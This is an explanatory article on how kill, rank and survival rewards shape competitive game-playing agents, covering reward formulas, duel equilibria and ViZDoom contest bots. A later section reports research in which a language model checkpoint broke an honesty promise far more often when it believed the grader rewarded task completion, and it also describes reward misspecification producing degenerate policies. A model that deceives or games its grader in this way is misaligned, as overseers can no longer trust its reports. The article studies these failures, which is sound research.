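# Kill rewards, rank rewards and survival rewards in competitive games

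## What do the three rewards pay for, and when is killing terminal, instrumental or incidental?

Programs that learn to play competitive games, called agents, learn from a score, and the training's designer decides what counts toward it. Where players can kill one another, three kinds of reward are common. A kill reward gives an agent points for each opponent it kills. A survival reward gives the agent points for each time step it stays alive, or takes points away when it dies. A rank reward depends only on the agent's finishing place. Its extreme form, the last-standing reward, gives points only to the final survivor.

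An agent trained on any of these rewards may end up shooting at its rivals, but the role of the shooting differs between them. Killing can be what the agent is rewarded for, a step towards that, or a by-product of something else. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the standard setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent observes its environment and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. After each action, it receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one complete play of the game, and the return is the sum of the agent's rewards over the episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

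Most training methods count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The choice of γ can make a reward for winning negligible early in a match. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the shooting game Doom with γ = 0.99. Their agent chose a new action every fifth frame, and Doom runs at 35 frames a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about half its size. At that rate, a reward for winning a ten-minute match would count for less than a billionth of a billionth of its size at the start of the match. A kill reward is discounted much less because it arrives during play.

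When several agents learn in the same game, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theory's usual solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock–paper–scissors, two players are in equilibrium when each chooses among the three signs at random with equal probability, since neither can do better by playing differently. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A constant-sum game is slightly more general: the payoffs always add up to the same total, which need not be zero.

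### The rewards as formulas

Write kₜ for the number of opponents the agent kills at step t and sₜ for its suicides at that step. The kill reward gives the return

G = Σ γᵗ (kₜ − sₜ),

which without discounting (γ = 1) is simply kills minus suicides. This is Doom's "frag" count, the score that Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), in *ViZDoom Competitions*, used to compare Doom-playing programs. The formula has no term for dying at someone else's hands. Such a death costs the agent only the kills it might have made in the meantime, which is little if the game lets dead players respawn, that is, return to the same match.

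For the survival reward, let T be the step at which the agent dies. A payment of 1 for every step alive gives

G = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ),

or just T if there is no discounting. The other version charges an amount c at the moment of death, so that G = −cγᵀ. The two are closer than they look. In a game without a time limit and with γ = 0.99, the payment for living comes to 100 − 100γᵀ, which is a constant plus a death charge of 100. Take the discounting away and they come apart. An agent that is certain to die sooner or later then pays the same charge whenever it dies, and has no reason to put it off.

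The rank reward reads off the agent's finishing place p:

G = f(p),

where f never rises as the place gets worse. In a four-player match f might pay 3, 2, 1 and 0 for first to fourth place. The last-standing reward sets f(1) = 1 and everything else to 0. Either way the payoffs of all players add up to a fixed total (6 in the one case, 1 in the other), provided that there are no ties and no discounting, so the match is constant-sum. Kill and survival rewards carry no such guarantee: a match can contain many kills or none, and all the players can live long or die early.

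Real training setups often mix these rewards. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) describes a small arena whose reward has four adjustable numbers: the reward for each step alive, for each step dead, for each kill, and for the moment of death. Setting all but one to zero gives a pure kill or survival reward, but none of the four is a reward for finishing place. Fanti also varied the condition that ends an episode, which is as much a part of the incentive as the rewards are. An agent rewarded for each step alive loses future reward by killing its last rival if the episode stops when one player remains, but not if it runs until everyone is dead.

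### A test for terminal, instrumental and incidental killings

An opponent's death in the middle of a match can be classified by comparing the agent's return with what it would have been had the opponent lived. The death is terminal if the agent is rewarded for it directly, whatever happens afterwards. It is instrumental if it raises the return through its consequences, such as a better finishing place, one fewer player to dodge, or a dropped medical kit. It is incidental if it leaves the return unchanged or lowers it. A death can be both terminal and instrumental, for example when the agent is rewarded for a kill that also removes the only player shooting at it.

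*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related test for what an artificial agent intends. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

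In the arena, the test is whether the agent would still have reason to shoot if its rival were certain to die anyway. An agent rewarded for being the last one standing would not, because hiding behind a crate would work equally well and would usually be safer. If the reward is for kills, the agent would still have reason to shoot, because it gains nothing from a death it did not cause; the test would have to guarantee a kill credited to the agent. If the agent was shooting at a box that blocked its way to a medical kit, and the rival was standing harmlessly behind the box, guaranteeing the rival's death would not change the agent's reason to shoot, so the killing was incidental.

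An agent can also act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. For these cases, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if added to the alternative, would make it as good as the chosen action. If a risky attack is worthwhile only because it yields both safety and the victim's supplies, both count as intended.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the formal counterpart for incentives, the "instrumental control incentive". In a diagram of the game, arrows run from causes to effects, with the agent's decision at one end and its reward at the other. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, such as whether a particular rival is alive, if under every optimal policy its choice would still make a difference to the expected reward when it could affect the reward only through that variable, with its other effects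 held fixed. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The agent therefore has no such incentive on side effects, because no arrows lead from them to the reward.

Under a last-standing reward, killing a rival directly improves the agent's place, which determines its reward. Under a survival reward, killing helps less directly, by reducing the fire the agent faces so that it stays alive for more steps. This works only if the rival could have hurt the agent or used up something it needed. If an unbreakable wall separates the two for the whole match, killing the rival no longer helps the agent survive, even though the reward formula is the same.

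Three features of the definition affect how well it can classify killing as terminal, instrumental or incidental. It also covers the terminal case, as a chain in which an arrow runs directly from the variable to the reward. It requires only that controlling the variable would make a difference, in either direction, so an incentive to keep a rival alive also qualifies. And the diagram doesn't distinguish a strong reason to kill from a negligible one. The theorems assume a single decision, but choosing one policy for a whole episode counts as one.

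### Who caused the death

Suppose one opponent is the first to die in a four-player arena without respawning. The agent may have shot it, another player may have shot it, or it may have died by its own mistake, such as walking into lava. For the rank reward, we assume that the surviving players are equally likely to finish in each of the remaining places.

| Cause of the opponent's death | Kill reward (1 per kill) | Rank reward (3, 2, 1, 0 by place) | Survival reward (1 per step alive) |
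|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's shot | Pays 1 | Expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 | Pays nothing for the death |
| Another player's shot | Pays nothing | Expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 | Pays nothing for the death |
| The opponent's own mistake | Pays nothing | Expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 | Pays nothing for the death |

A kill reward depends on who did the killing. In a match without respawning, the agent even loses a chance at reward whenever an opponent dies some other way, because one fewer target remains. If three opponents are left and one dies this way, the agent can make at most two more kills.

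The rank reward doesn't depend on who made the kill. Once another player has taken fourth place, the agent's expected reward is higher by the same half point whoever fired. With a last-standing reward, the agent's chance of winning likewise rises from one in four to one in three. Both figures assume that the remaining players have equal chances, which a kill can change. If the killer picks up the victim's weapon, the agent is better off being the killer than facing the killer, and if shooting gives away the agent's position, it is better off staying out of the fight. But these differences affect what happens next, and neither reward scores them directly.

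Killing is instrumental under a rank reward because it is one way to make a rival finish lower. The reward depends only on the agent's place, which would improve just as much if the rival surrendered or lost its connection. This holds even though a rival's death is almost certain to improve the agent's place, and even with two players left, when that death wins the game.

The survival column shows only direct rewards, which are zero for every death. Indirectly, a death may or may not help the agent live longer. Fanti judges that in an arena that rewards only being alive and continues until all agents are dead, attacking others brings no significant advantage as long as the safe area is big enough. So whether killing is instrumental or incidental under a survival reward depends on the surroundings.

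### When a reward pays for the means

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards, so a state that gives no reward now can still have a high value as a means to later reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) identify terminal goals with reward and instrumental goals with value, and ask what happens when the designer's reward includes some of the value.

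The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state that gives no reward. From there it can reach a middle state that gives a reward of −1 per step, and from the middle state it can reach a goal that gives a large reward, M, and returns it to the common state. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state, the best policy goes straight through the middle state and averages about 0.19 per step. If the designer changes the middle state's reward to 1 per step because that state leads to the goal, staying there earns 1 per step, while moving on to the goal averages only about 0.21. The agent then stays in the middle state forever and loses 1 per step under the original reward, which is the worst possible result.

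Under a last-standing reward, killing is useful because it helps an agent win. Adding a kill bonus also rewards killing for its own sake. How much harm this can do depends on how many kills are available. There is always another kill available when players respawn, but without respawning, an agent in a four-player match can get at most three, which limits how far the bonus can pull it away from winning.

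Designers often accept the risk knowingly, because rare rewards are hard to learn from. Lample and Chaplot added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to guide learning towards the real objective. Their agent was rewarded for picking up items and penalized for losing health or ammunition. Picking up a medical kit was therefore an end in itself under the training reward, as well as a means to more frags.

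### What the reward pays for and what the agent pursues

The terms terminal, instrumental and incidental classify the reward, and the reward formula cannot settle what a trained policy has come to pursue, if "pursue" is even the right word. In Fanti's arena, for example, two agents rewarded only for being alive, in episodes that ran until both were dead, did not seek each other out but almost always attacked when the other came within range. In another variant, each kill earned a reward of 100, yet kills stayed close to zero. Training lasted only 10 million steps, so lack of skill may explain some of this. Still, anyone inferring the rewards from the behaviour would have matched them to the wrong variants.

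Longer training does not remove the difficulty, because different aims can earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of learning to collect the coin that brought the reward. During training, running to the end also collected the coin. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* sets a stricter standard, under which an agent seeks reward itself only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A Doom agent with a high frag count has not met that standard, because it has never had to make that choice.

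To find out, an experimenter has to create conditions in which the candidate explanations predict different behavior. Højmark and colleagues did this with language models, which can hold beliefs about how a grader will score them. They trained copies of the same model on documents that described opposite grading rules, then compared the copies' behavior. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader during training, though later checkpoints might have looked much the same from outside.

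Game agents like those in Fanti's arena hold no such beliefs about a grader, but the experimenter can change the game instead. One could put a trained agent in an arena where a rival is certain to die within seconds and see whether the agent still fires at it. The result would need careful interpretation. Ward and colleagues show that intentions can be inferred from behaviour if the agent adapts optimally to such changes, but an agent that has only learned to fire at whatever moves will keep firing.

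## How does the same duel play out under each reward?

Two players duel with no cover and no items to collect. Each turn, both decide simultaneously whether to shoot, and each shot kills with probability p. The reward is almost the only thing that can vary, so one can calculate its effect exactly. Kehagias (2023) solved the version with a survival reward in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*.

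In that version each player earns 1 for every turn it is alive, discounted by γ, and nothing for killing. A player who kills its rival goes on earning 1 per turn forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 10, the most a player can get. One can also read γ = 0.9 as a 10% chance that the match stops after each turn. Kehagias lets the two players differ in accuracy, but the examples here use p = 0.5 for both unless noted otherwise.

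### When only survival pays

A strategy is stationary if it ignores the past: as long as both players are alive, the player shoots with the same probability every turn. Call these probabilities x₁ and x₂. As a share of the maximum, the first player's expected payoff is

v₁ = [1 − γ(1 − px₁(1 − px₂))] / [1 − γ(1 − px₁)(1 − px₂)].

If the rival never shoots, x₂ is 0, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and v₁ is 1 whatever the first player does. Shooting a harmless rival gains the first player nothing, because they would live forever anyway.

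If the rival shoots with any positive probability, v₁ rises with x₁, so shooting every turn is strictly best. Killing the rival prevents it from shooting in later turns, though it can still shoot in the turn it dies. Against a rival who always shoots, holding fire yields 0.18 and shooting back yields 0.42.

Kehagias concludes that the duel has exactly two stationary equilibria. Either neither player ever shoots and each gets 1, or both shoot every turn and each gets about 0.42. Shooting only some of the time can't be part of an equilibrium, because the other player then does best to shoot every turn, which makes shooting every turn best for the first player too. Killing is instrumental in the violent equilibrium, since each player has a reason to shoot only because the other is shooting.

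The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a similar point in the early 1970s, in a paper on three-player duels that Kehagias cites. He observed that a player who passes gives the opponent no reason to shoot back, at least as far as the opponent's survival is concerned. Chow (1996) reports in *Archive discussion*, a Usenet post, that Knuth agreed the paper was seriously flawed after Chow questioned its argument that everyone passing is optimal only with three players. But Knuth's observation doesn't depend on that argument, and Kehagias's formula supports it for two players.

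Unconditional peace, in which each player holds fire whatever the other does, is an equilibrium, but holding fire is a best response only if a player is certain that its rival will never shoot. If it expects the rival to shoot on one turn in a hundred, holding fire is worth 0.957 and shooting every turn is worth 0.992. Among stationary strategies, always shooting is never worse than holding fire, and it is better against every rival except one who never shoots.

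The result also depends on the survivor continuing to receive rewards. If the episode ended as soon as one player remained, with a final reward of 1 for that turn, a player who kept shooting at a harmless rival would reduce its total reward from 10 to about 2.6. Even against a rival who shot every turn, it would do better to hold fire (1.8) than to shoot back (1.6), so neither player would ever have a reason to shoot.

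### Peace backed by a threat

Players who remember what has happened can make peace sturdier. In what game theorists call a grim strategy, a player holds fire until someone shoots, and from then on shoots every turn. Consider a player who fires first against such a rival. It earns 1 for the current turn. Its shot then either kills the rival, leaving it with 10, or misses and starts a permanent exchange of fire, which is worth 4.19 (the 0.42 from before, measured in turns):

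1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4.19) = 7.39.

Peace was worth 10, so shooting first loses a player 2.61 turns of survival. Kehagias's proof allows one quiet turn before the reply, which reduces the loss to 2.35. Either way, shooting first loses turns for every discount factor and every accuracy strictly between 0 and 1, so peace between two grim players is always an equilibrium.

The journal version, *On the Nash equilibria of a simple discounted duel* (Kehagias, 2024), adds that this equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The players would therefore carry out the threat to shoot. Once the shooting has started, each player expects the other to continue, and shooting is the best reply to a rival who shoots.

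Using the same numbers, suppose a grim rival has a fixed chance each turn of opening fire unprovoked. Waiting is still better than striking first as long as that chance stays below about 6%, compared with a threshold of zero for unconditional peace.

The threat requires memory. After a missed shot both players are alive, as they were before it, so a policy that depends only on who is alive acts the same whether or not a player has broken the truce. Two agents with such policies can play only the stationary equilibria.

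If players can remember earlier turns, however, survival rewards support many outcomes besides peace. Kehagias shows that for γ close enough to 1, it can be an equilibrium for two players to shoot for an agreed number of opening turns and then stop for good. The threat of being shot at forever enforces the fighting as well as the truce, because it also applies to a player who sits out the opening turns. With one opening turn and the numbers above, taking part is worth 5.5 turns and sitting out is worth 2.9.

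The reverse arrangement, a truce until an agreed turn, always fails because each player gains by shooting one turn earlier. For example, if both players are due to start shooting on the second turn, sticking to the plan is worth 4.77 to a player, but shooting on the first turn is worth 7.39.

### Adding a reward for the kill

Each player now also gets a bonus k for killing the other, measured in the same units as the survival reward, so k = 3 makes a kill worth three turns of life. The bonus counts even if both players die in the same turn.

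With any positive bonus, unconditional peace is no longer an equilibrium. Shooting at a rival who never shoots still doesn't reduce the shooter's survival, but it now earns about 0.82k, which is less than k only because of discounting. The only remaining stationary equilibrium is for both players to always shoot.

Peace lasts longer when a threat backs it, and we can calculate how much longer from Kehagias's rules. The calculation below is not in the paper, which leaves payoffs for killing to future work.

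Start with the kills a player can expect from a permanent exchange of fire. Call the discounted number D. In each turn the player hits with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.25 both miss and the situation repeats:

D = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.25D), so D = 0.581.

A player who breaks the peace has one free shot first, and reaches the exchange of fire only if it misses:

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.581) = 0.711.

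A player who breaks the peace therefore gains 0.711k in bonuses but loses 2.61 turns of survival. Breaking the peace is worthwhile once k exceeds 2.61 / 0.711, or about 3.7. Above that value, no other threat could keep the peace, because shooting at a rival every turn is the worst a player can do to it.

For two equally accurate players the general threshold is

k* = γ(1 − p) / [(1 − γ)(1 + γp(1 − p))].

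More patient players can keep the peace under a larger bonus, up to almost 40 turns at γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5. Greater accuracy lowers the limit because a good shot's target seldom survives to retaliate. With γ back at 0.9, the limit is 7.5 turns for two poor shots (p = 0.1) and only 0.8 for two good ones (p = 0.9).

Kehagias's one remark about kill bonuses is that both players can still be better off never shooting than always shooting, provided γ is close enough to 1. This compares two outcomes but doesn't establish whether a player would stick to the better one.

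If two equally accurate players shoot at each other indefinitely, each can expect as many kills as deaths, 0.581 of each after discounting. A kill earns k and a death forfeits a future worth 10, so both players prefer peace as long as k is below 10. When k is between 3.7 and 10, both would be better off at peace, but neither can be trusted not to shoot.

| Kill bonus k, in turns of survival | Unconditional peace is an equilibrium | Peace backed by a threat is an equilibrium | Both prefer peace to mutual shooting |
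|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0, up to about 3.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| From about 3.7 to 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Above 10 | No | No | No |

When only kills are rewarded, players who don't fight earn nothing. Retaliation can reduce an attacker's expected kills from 0.82 to 0.71, but it cannot leave the attacker worse off than if neither player had fought. Both players also do better by fighting each other, with 0.58 expected kills each instead of none.

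Later in 2023 the same author published a duel with killing payoffs built in. In Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs*, a player gets a for killing its rival and loses b for dying. Time spent alive pays nothing, there is no discounting, and if nobody ever dies both players get 0. Always shooting is the only stationary equilibrium here too. Two grim players with equal accuracy can keep the peace only if

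b/a > (1 + p(1 − p)) / (1 − p),

which is 2.5 at p = 0.5. A player's own death has to cost it at least two and a half times what a kill brings in. The condition is the same for tit-for-tat, the milder strategy of starting peacefully and then copying whatever the rival did last.

This agrees with the threshold for the survival duel, where a death loses the agent 10 and the bonus can go up to 3.67. The ratio of the two is 2.72, and it falls to the same 2.5 as γ approaches 1.

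Unequal accuracy makes peace harder to keep, because the more accurate player has more to gain from a fight. If one player hits 60% of the time and the other 30%, the formula for unequal players requires b/a to exceed 5.6 for the more accurate player and only about 1.01 for the other. Both conditions have to hold, so peace requires b/a to exceed 5.6.

All of these truces also assume that nobody knows which turn will be the last. If the players do know, even a tiny kill bonus leads both to shoot from the first turn. On the last turn, both shoot because no reply can follow. On the turn before, holding fire would not prevent that shooting, so both shoot then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Without a bonus, shooting a harmless rival on the last turn gains nothing, so peace remains one of the equilibria.

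Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, reach a similar result with different preferences. Their players never miss, and the number of rounds is fixed. Each player wants above all to survive and, when two outcomes are equal in that respect, prefers the one with fewer surviving opponents, whoever kills them. However weak this second preference is, it makes firing in every round the dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does), so both players die. The duel is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by attacking but both would be better off if neither did.

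### When only the last one standing is paid

The final version of the duel removes the survival reward and the kill bonus and rewards only the result. A player gets 1 if it outlives its rival, 0 if its rival outlives it, and 0.5 for a draw, whether both die together or neither ever dies. There is no discounting.

Peace is now a draw, worth 0.5 to each. Mutual shooting is also worth 0.5. In the turn that settles the duel there are three equally likely outcomes at p = 0.5 (the first player alone survives, the second alone survives, or neither does), so each player's expected payoff is

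1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A player who fires first against a grim rival wins at once with probability 0.5. If it misses, it enters an even fight worth 0.5:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Under the rank reward, no threat of retaliation can sustain peace. Retaliation worked under the survival reward because a permanent exchange of fire was much worse than peace. Under the rank reward, the two are worth exactly the same, so a player can take a free first shot and be no worse off if it misses. For equally accurate players who hit with probability p, shooting first yields (1 + p)/2, which is more than the one half that peace yields whenever p is above zero.

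This duel is a special case of the one with terminal payoffs. Doubling every payoff and subtracting 1 makes a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so a = b. The ratio is therefore 1, but Kehagias's condition for peace requires 2.5 at p = 0.5 and more than 1 at every accuracy. For unequal players, the two conditions for peace can't both hold when a = b.

The qualification in Knuth's remark matters here. A player who passes still removes any reason its rival had to shoot in self-defence. But the rival now wants to be the only survivor, and a harmless player who stays alive prevents that as much as a dangerous one does. Against a player who never shoots, shooting every turn raises the rival's payoff from 0.5 to a certain 1.

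The breakdown of peace does not reduce the pair's total payoff, however, because their payoffs add up to 1 whether they fight or not. In the survival duel, each player lost 5.8 of its 10 turns to mutual shooting, so both could gain from a truce. Under the rank reward, whatever one player gains from a truce, the other loses. If one player hits 60% of the time and the other 40%, fighting gives them about 0.63 and 0.37. A truce would give them 0.5 each, so the worse shot would welcome it, but the better shot has no reason to agree. This conflict comes from the ranking itself, whatever the weapons.

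Changing the value of a draw can make fighting worse than peace for both players without making peace stable. Suppose a double death counts as a loss for both, while a match in which nobody dies still gives each player 0.5. Mutual shooting is now worth a third to each player. Firing first is still worth two thirds, which beats 0.5, so the players fight and both end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

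Taking turns doesn't help either. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) studies duels in which players shoot one at a time, can't pass, and receive a payoff only if they are the last survivor. If the first shooter hits with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, the first wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), which is two thirds when both hit half the time. If the rules allowed passing, a player who passed would give the first shot to a rival with every reason to take it, and its own chance of winning would drop to one third.

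## What do agents learn when the score counts kills?

In the duels above, a player can die only once. In two contests for Doom-playing programs, held in 2016 and 2017, players returned to the match after dying and lost no points when an opponent killed them. Under these rules, an agent has a lot to gain from fighting and little to lose.

### The contests

The contestants were bots, programs that received only the screen picture a human player would see. It included the bot's own health and ammunition, but no map or list of where the other players were. The game ran in real time, so a bot that took too long to choose an action missed frames. Each match was a ten-minute deathmatch, in which every player fights for itself.

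Wydmuch and colleagues organised the contests, which had two tracks. In Track 1, the bots' makers knew the map in advance, and the only weapon was a rocket launcher. The map was cramped, and a rocket that hits a nearby wall injures whoever fired it, so the bots often killed themselves. In Track 2, the maps were new to the bots, which started with a pistol and had to find better weapons.

The 2016 contest had twelve matches per track. A dead bot respawned immediately, as far as possible from the other players, and was invulnerable for two seconds. Nine bots entered Track 1 but at most eight could play at once, so each sat out one of the first nine matches. The organisers ranked the bots by total frags (kills minus suicides).

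### Why the points have no fixed total

The victim of a kill lost no points, so the bots' total score rose with every kill and fell with every suicide. The game was therefore not constant-sum.

The total number of frags could vary widely between matches, according to the 2016 results published by ViZDoom, the contest platform. In the first match of Track 1, the eight bots scored a total of 186 frags. In the second they scored 53, mostly because a bot called Clyde was replaced by one called Ivomi, which scored −81 in that match.

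The players' total score can stay constant even when they respawn. *Faynt* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee that train on a zero-sum reward in games that continue after each lost life. Doom's score would be nearly zero-sum if the victim of each kill lost a point, but suicides would still lower the total.

Since the combined score can grow, two bots could both gain by taking turns shooting each other. Each would collect kills and lose no points for dying. Two players in a constant-sum game could not both gain this way. ViZDoom's *Visual Doom AI Competition (VDAIC) 2017* (2017), the rules page for the second contest, forbids bots to cooperate.

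The contest's prizes depended on rank. Ratcliffe, Devlin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Clyde* that being killed leaves a bot's own frag count unchanged but raises a competitor's. A bot trying to win the contest therefore had some reason to deny its closest rival a kill. Clyde's training gave it no such reason, because it earned 10 points for a kill, lost 10 for a suicide and earned 1 for each item it picked up.

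### Opponents that come back

Respawning lets a bot earn rewards for killing the same opponents repeatedly. F1, the winner of Track 1 in 2016, averaged 54 kills a match. Without respawning, a bot in an eight-player match could kill at most seven opponents.

An agent rewarded for each kill does best when its victims return quickly, preferably weak and close by, because a rival who stays out of the game is one fewer target. A reward for being the last one standing gives the opposite incentive, since a rival who returns has to be beaten again.

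Respawning also makes dying less harmful to the agent. Wu and Tian (2017), who describe building F1 in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, noticed that their bots seldom picked up ammunition, even after running out. They explain that this mattered little in a deathmatch because a dead player respawns with ammunition.

Clyde's play fits its reward closely. According to Ratcliffe and colleagues, it shot as often as possible without saving ammunition and did nothing to preserve its life except avoid suicide. It died 509 times in eleven matches and lost no points for 426 of those deaths. The reward may not fully explain this behavior. Ratcliffe and colleagues suspect that training settled on a simple strategy too early, so better training with the same reward might have produced a more careful bot.

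### Dying more and winning

The published totals let us separate suicides from deaths caused by opponents. The last column below shows what each bot would have scored if it had also lost a point each time an opponent killed it.

| Contest | Bot | Kills | Suicides | Deaths at others' hands | Frags | Frags minus those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Track 1 | F1 (1st) | 597 | 38 | 375 | 559 | 184 |
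| 2016, Track 1 | Arnold (2nd) | 532 | 119 | 98 | 413 | 315 |
| 2016, Track 2 | IntelAct (1st) | 297 | 41 | 42 | 256 | 214 |
| 2016, Track 2 | Arnold (2nd) | 167 | 3 | 2 | 164 | 162 |
| 2017, Track 1 | Marvin (1st) | 315 | 67 | 146 | 248 | 102 |
| 2017, Track 1 | Arnold2 (2nd) | 314 | 69 | 222 | 245 | 23 |
| 2017, Track 2 | Arnold4 (1st) | 275 | 0 | 220 | 275 | 55 |
| 2017, Track 2 | YanShi (2nd) | 275 | 2 | 184 | 273 | 89 |

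In Track 1 of 2016, F1 died 413 times in all and Arnold 217 times, yet F1 won by 146 frags because it had 65 more kills and 81 fewer suicides. Opponents killed F1 almost four times as often as they killed Arnold, but those deaths didn't affect the score. If each of them had lowered an agent's score by just over half a point, Arnold would have won.

Track 2 is more extreme. Arnold died only five times in two hours of play and still lost to IntelAct by 92 frags. To reverse the result, the score would have had to deduct 2.3 points for each death at an opponent's hands. These figures hold only if the bots would have played the same way under a different score, which is doubtful for bots that learn from the score.

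Lample and Chaplot, whose training setup is described above, built Arnold. In a short companion paper, *Arnold* (Chaplot and Lample, 2017), they write that they trained the agent to optimise its kill-to-death ratio, and that it came second because the contest counted frags. This is weaker evidence for a contrast between the two objectives than it looks.

Lample and Chaplot rewarded their agent for kills and penalized it for suicides, with smaller terms for health, ammunition and items. The reward did not include the kill-to-death ratio, which they used to compare versions of the agent. The choice of measure affected that comparison. In fifteen-minute tests against Doom's built-in bots, adding a second neural network for exploring the map raised the ratio from 4.6 to 5.5 on the known map but lowered the agent's frags from 152 to 128. On unfamiliar maps, it improved both measures.

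A bigger problem is that Arnold's makers hard-coded it to crouch all the time. None of the 2016 bots could aim up or down, and Wydmuch and colleagues suspect that the others had never met a crouching player in training, so many shots missed. Crouching also slowed Arnold down, and Chaplot and Lample say this made it harder for the bot to follow and aim at enemies, which lowered its frag count. The hard-coded crouch could therefore explain both why Arnold died so rarely and why it lost the contest.

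The organisers disabled crouching in 2017, which allows a rough check of how much it had helped Arnold survive. IntelAct played Track 2 again as a baseline, and its death rate rose to about 3.6 times the 2016 level, presumably because the maps were smaller and the opponents better. The new version of Arnold died more than fifty times as often as the old one. Lample and Chaplot had made other changes too, such as dropping the separate exploring network and letting the bot sidestep. Even so, little of Arnold's survival record can be due to its reward.

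### What a death costs

How much risk should an agent accept for a kill? Let b be the reward for a kill, V the future reward the agent loses by dying, and q the chance that it dies in the attack. Suppose the attack is certain to kill, and that staying out of the fight neither earns nor costs anything. Attacking then changes the expected return by

b − qV,

so it pays if q is below b/V. If the attack kills only with probability h, the condition becomes q/h < b/V. The ratio b/V is then the largest number of deaths per kill that the agent can afford.

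With the frag score, b is 1. In 2016 V was close to zero because a dead bot returned to the match immediately with ammunition and two seconds of safety, so almost any risk was acceptable. The exception was dying by its own rocket. A bot that blows up both itself and an opponent gains one point and loses one, which is never worthwhile as long as V is positive.

For 2017 the organisers made every dead bot wait ten seconds before respawning. They wanted to encourage bots to try to survive instead of killing recklessly, and to limit how many frags strong bots could collect from weak ones. The delay does both, since it raises V for the bot that dies and makes its killer wait for the target to return.

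Was ten seconds enough? The organisers did not estimate V, but their totals for Marvin, the winner of Track 1, allow a rough calculation. Marvin made 315 kills and died 213 times in 100 minutes:

time dead = 213 × 10 = 2,130 seconds

time alive = 6,000 − 2,130 = 3,870 seconds

kills lost per death = 10 × 315 / 3,870 = 0.81.

With V at about 0.8, b/V is about 1.2. The probability of dying can't exceed 1, so the attack was worth making even if Marvin was certain to die in it. Trading its life for a kill still gained it about 0.2 kills.

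The figure of 0.8 kills assumes that Marvin would otherwise have stayed alive for the whole ten seconds. If it had kept dying at its usual rate, it would have made only about 0.5 kills in that time, which makes trading a death for a kill even better. But the calculation leaves out the armour and health that a bot loses when it dies. Using the higher figure, the trade would have gained nothing if that loss took away another 2.3 seconds' worth of kills. For Arnold2, which killed faster than Marvin while alive, the figure is 1.0 if it would have stayed alive and 0.5 if it had kept dying at its usual rate. So with the delay, a bot probably still lost less than one kill by dying, though the loss was closer to one than before.

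The 2017 bots did not play as if the penalty for dying had increased. The nine bots in Track 1 died 2,516 times in total. If they waited the full ten seconds after each death, they spent 47% of the contest waiting to respawn. Wydmuch and colleagues were disappointed to find about as many suicides as the year before. F1, which returned as a baseline, could not have adapted because its makers had trained it for the old rules.

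Marvin was a partial exception. It picked up 272 pieces of armour, while no other bot in the track picked up more than 57, and it also took the most medical kits. Opponents hit it more often than any other bot, yet it died least. This looks like surviving in order to get more kills, which a frag score should encourage when dying takes away playing time. But Marvin's maker, Ben Bell, had first trained it on recordings of human games, so it may have learned the habit from people. The habit also improved its score surprisingly little. Marvin died 78 fewer times than Arnold2, which gave it 13 more minutes of playing time, but it finished with only one more kill and two fewer suicides.

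### Why the frag count alone teaches too little

None of the bots described so far learned from kills alone. To score a kill with a rocket, an agent has to find an opponent, aim, fire, and hit a target that moves while the slow rocket is in flight. A new agent acts at random and almost never does all this. Lample and Chaplot explain that nearly all of its stored experience then carries a reward of zero, which leaves the training method almost nothing to learn from. When the agent does score a kill, the reward arrives some time after the actions that produced it, so it is hard to determine which of them helped.

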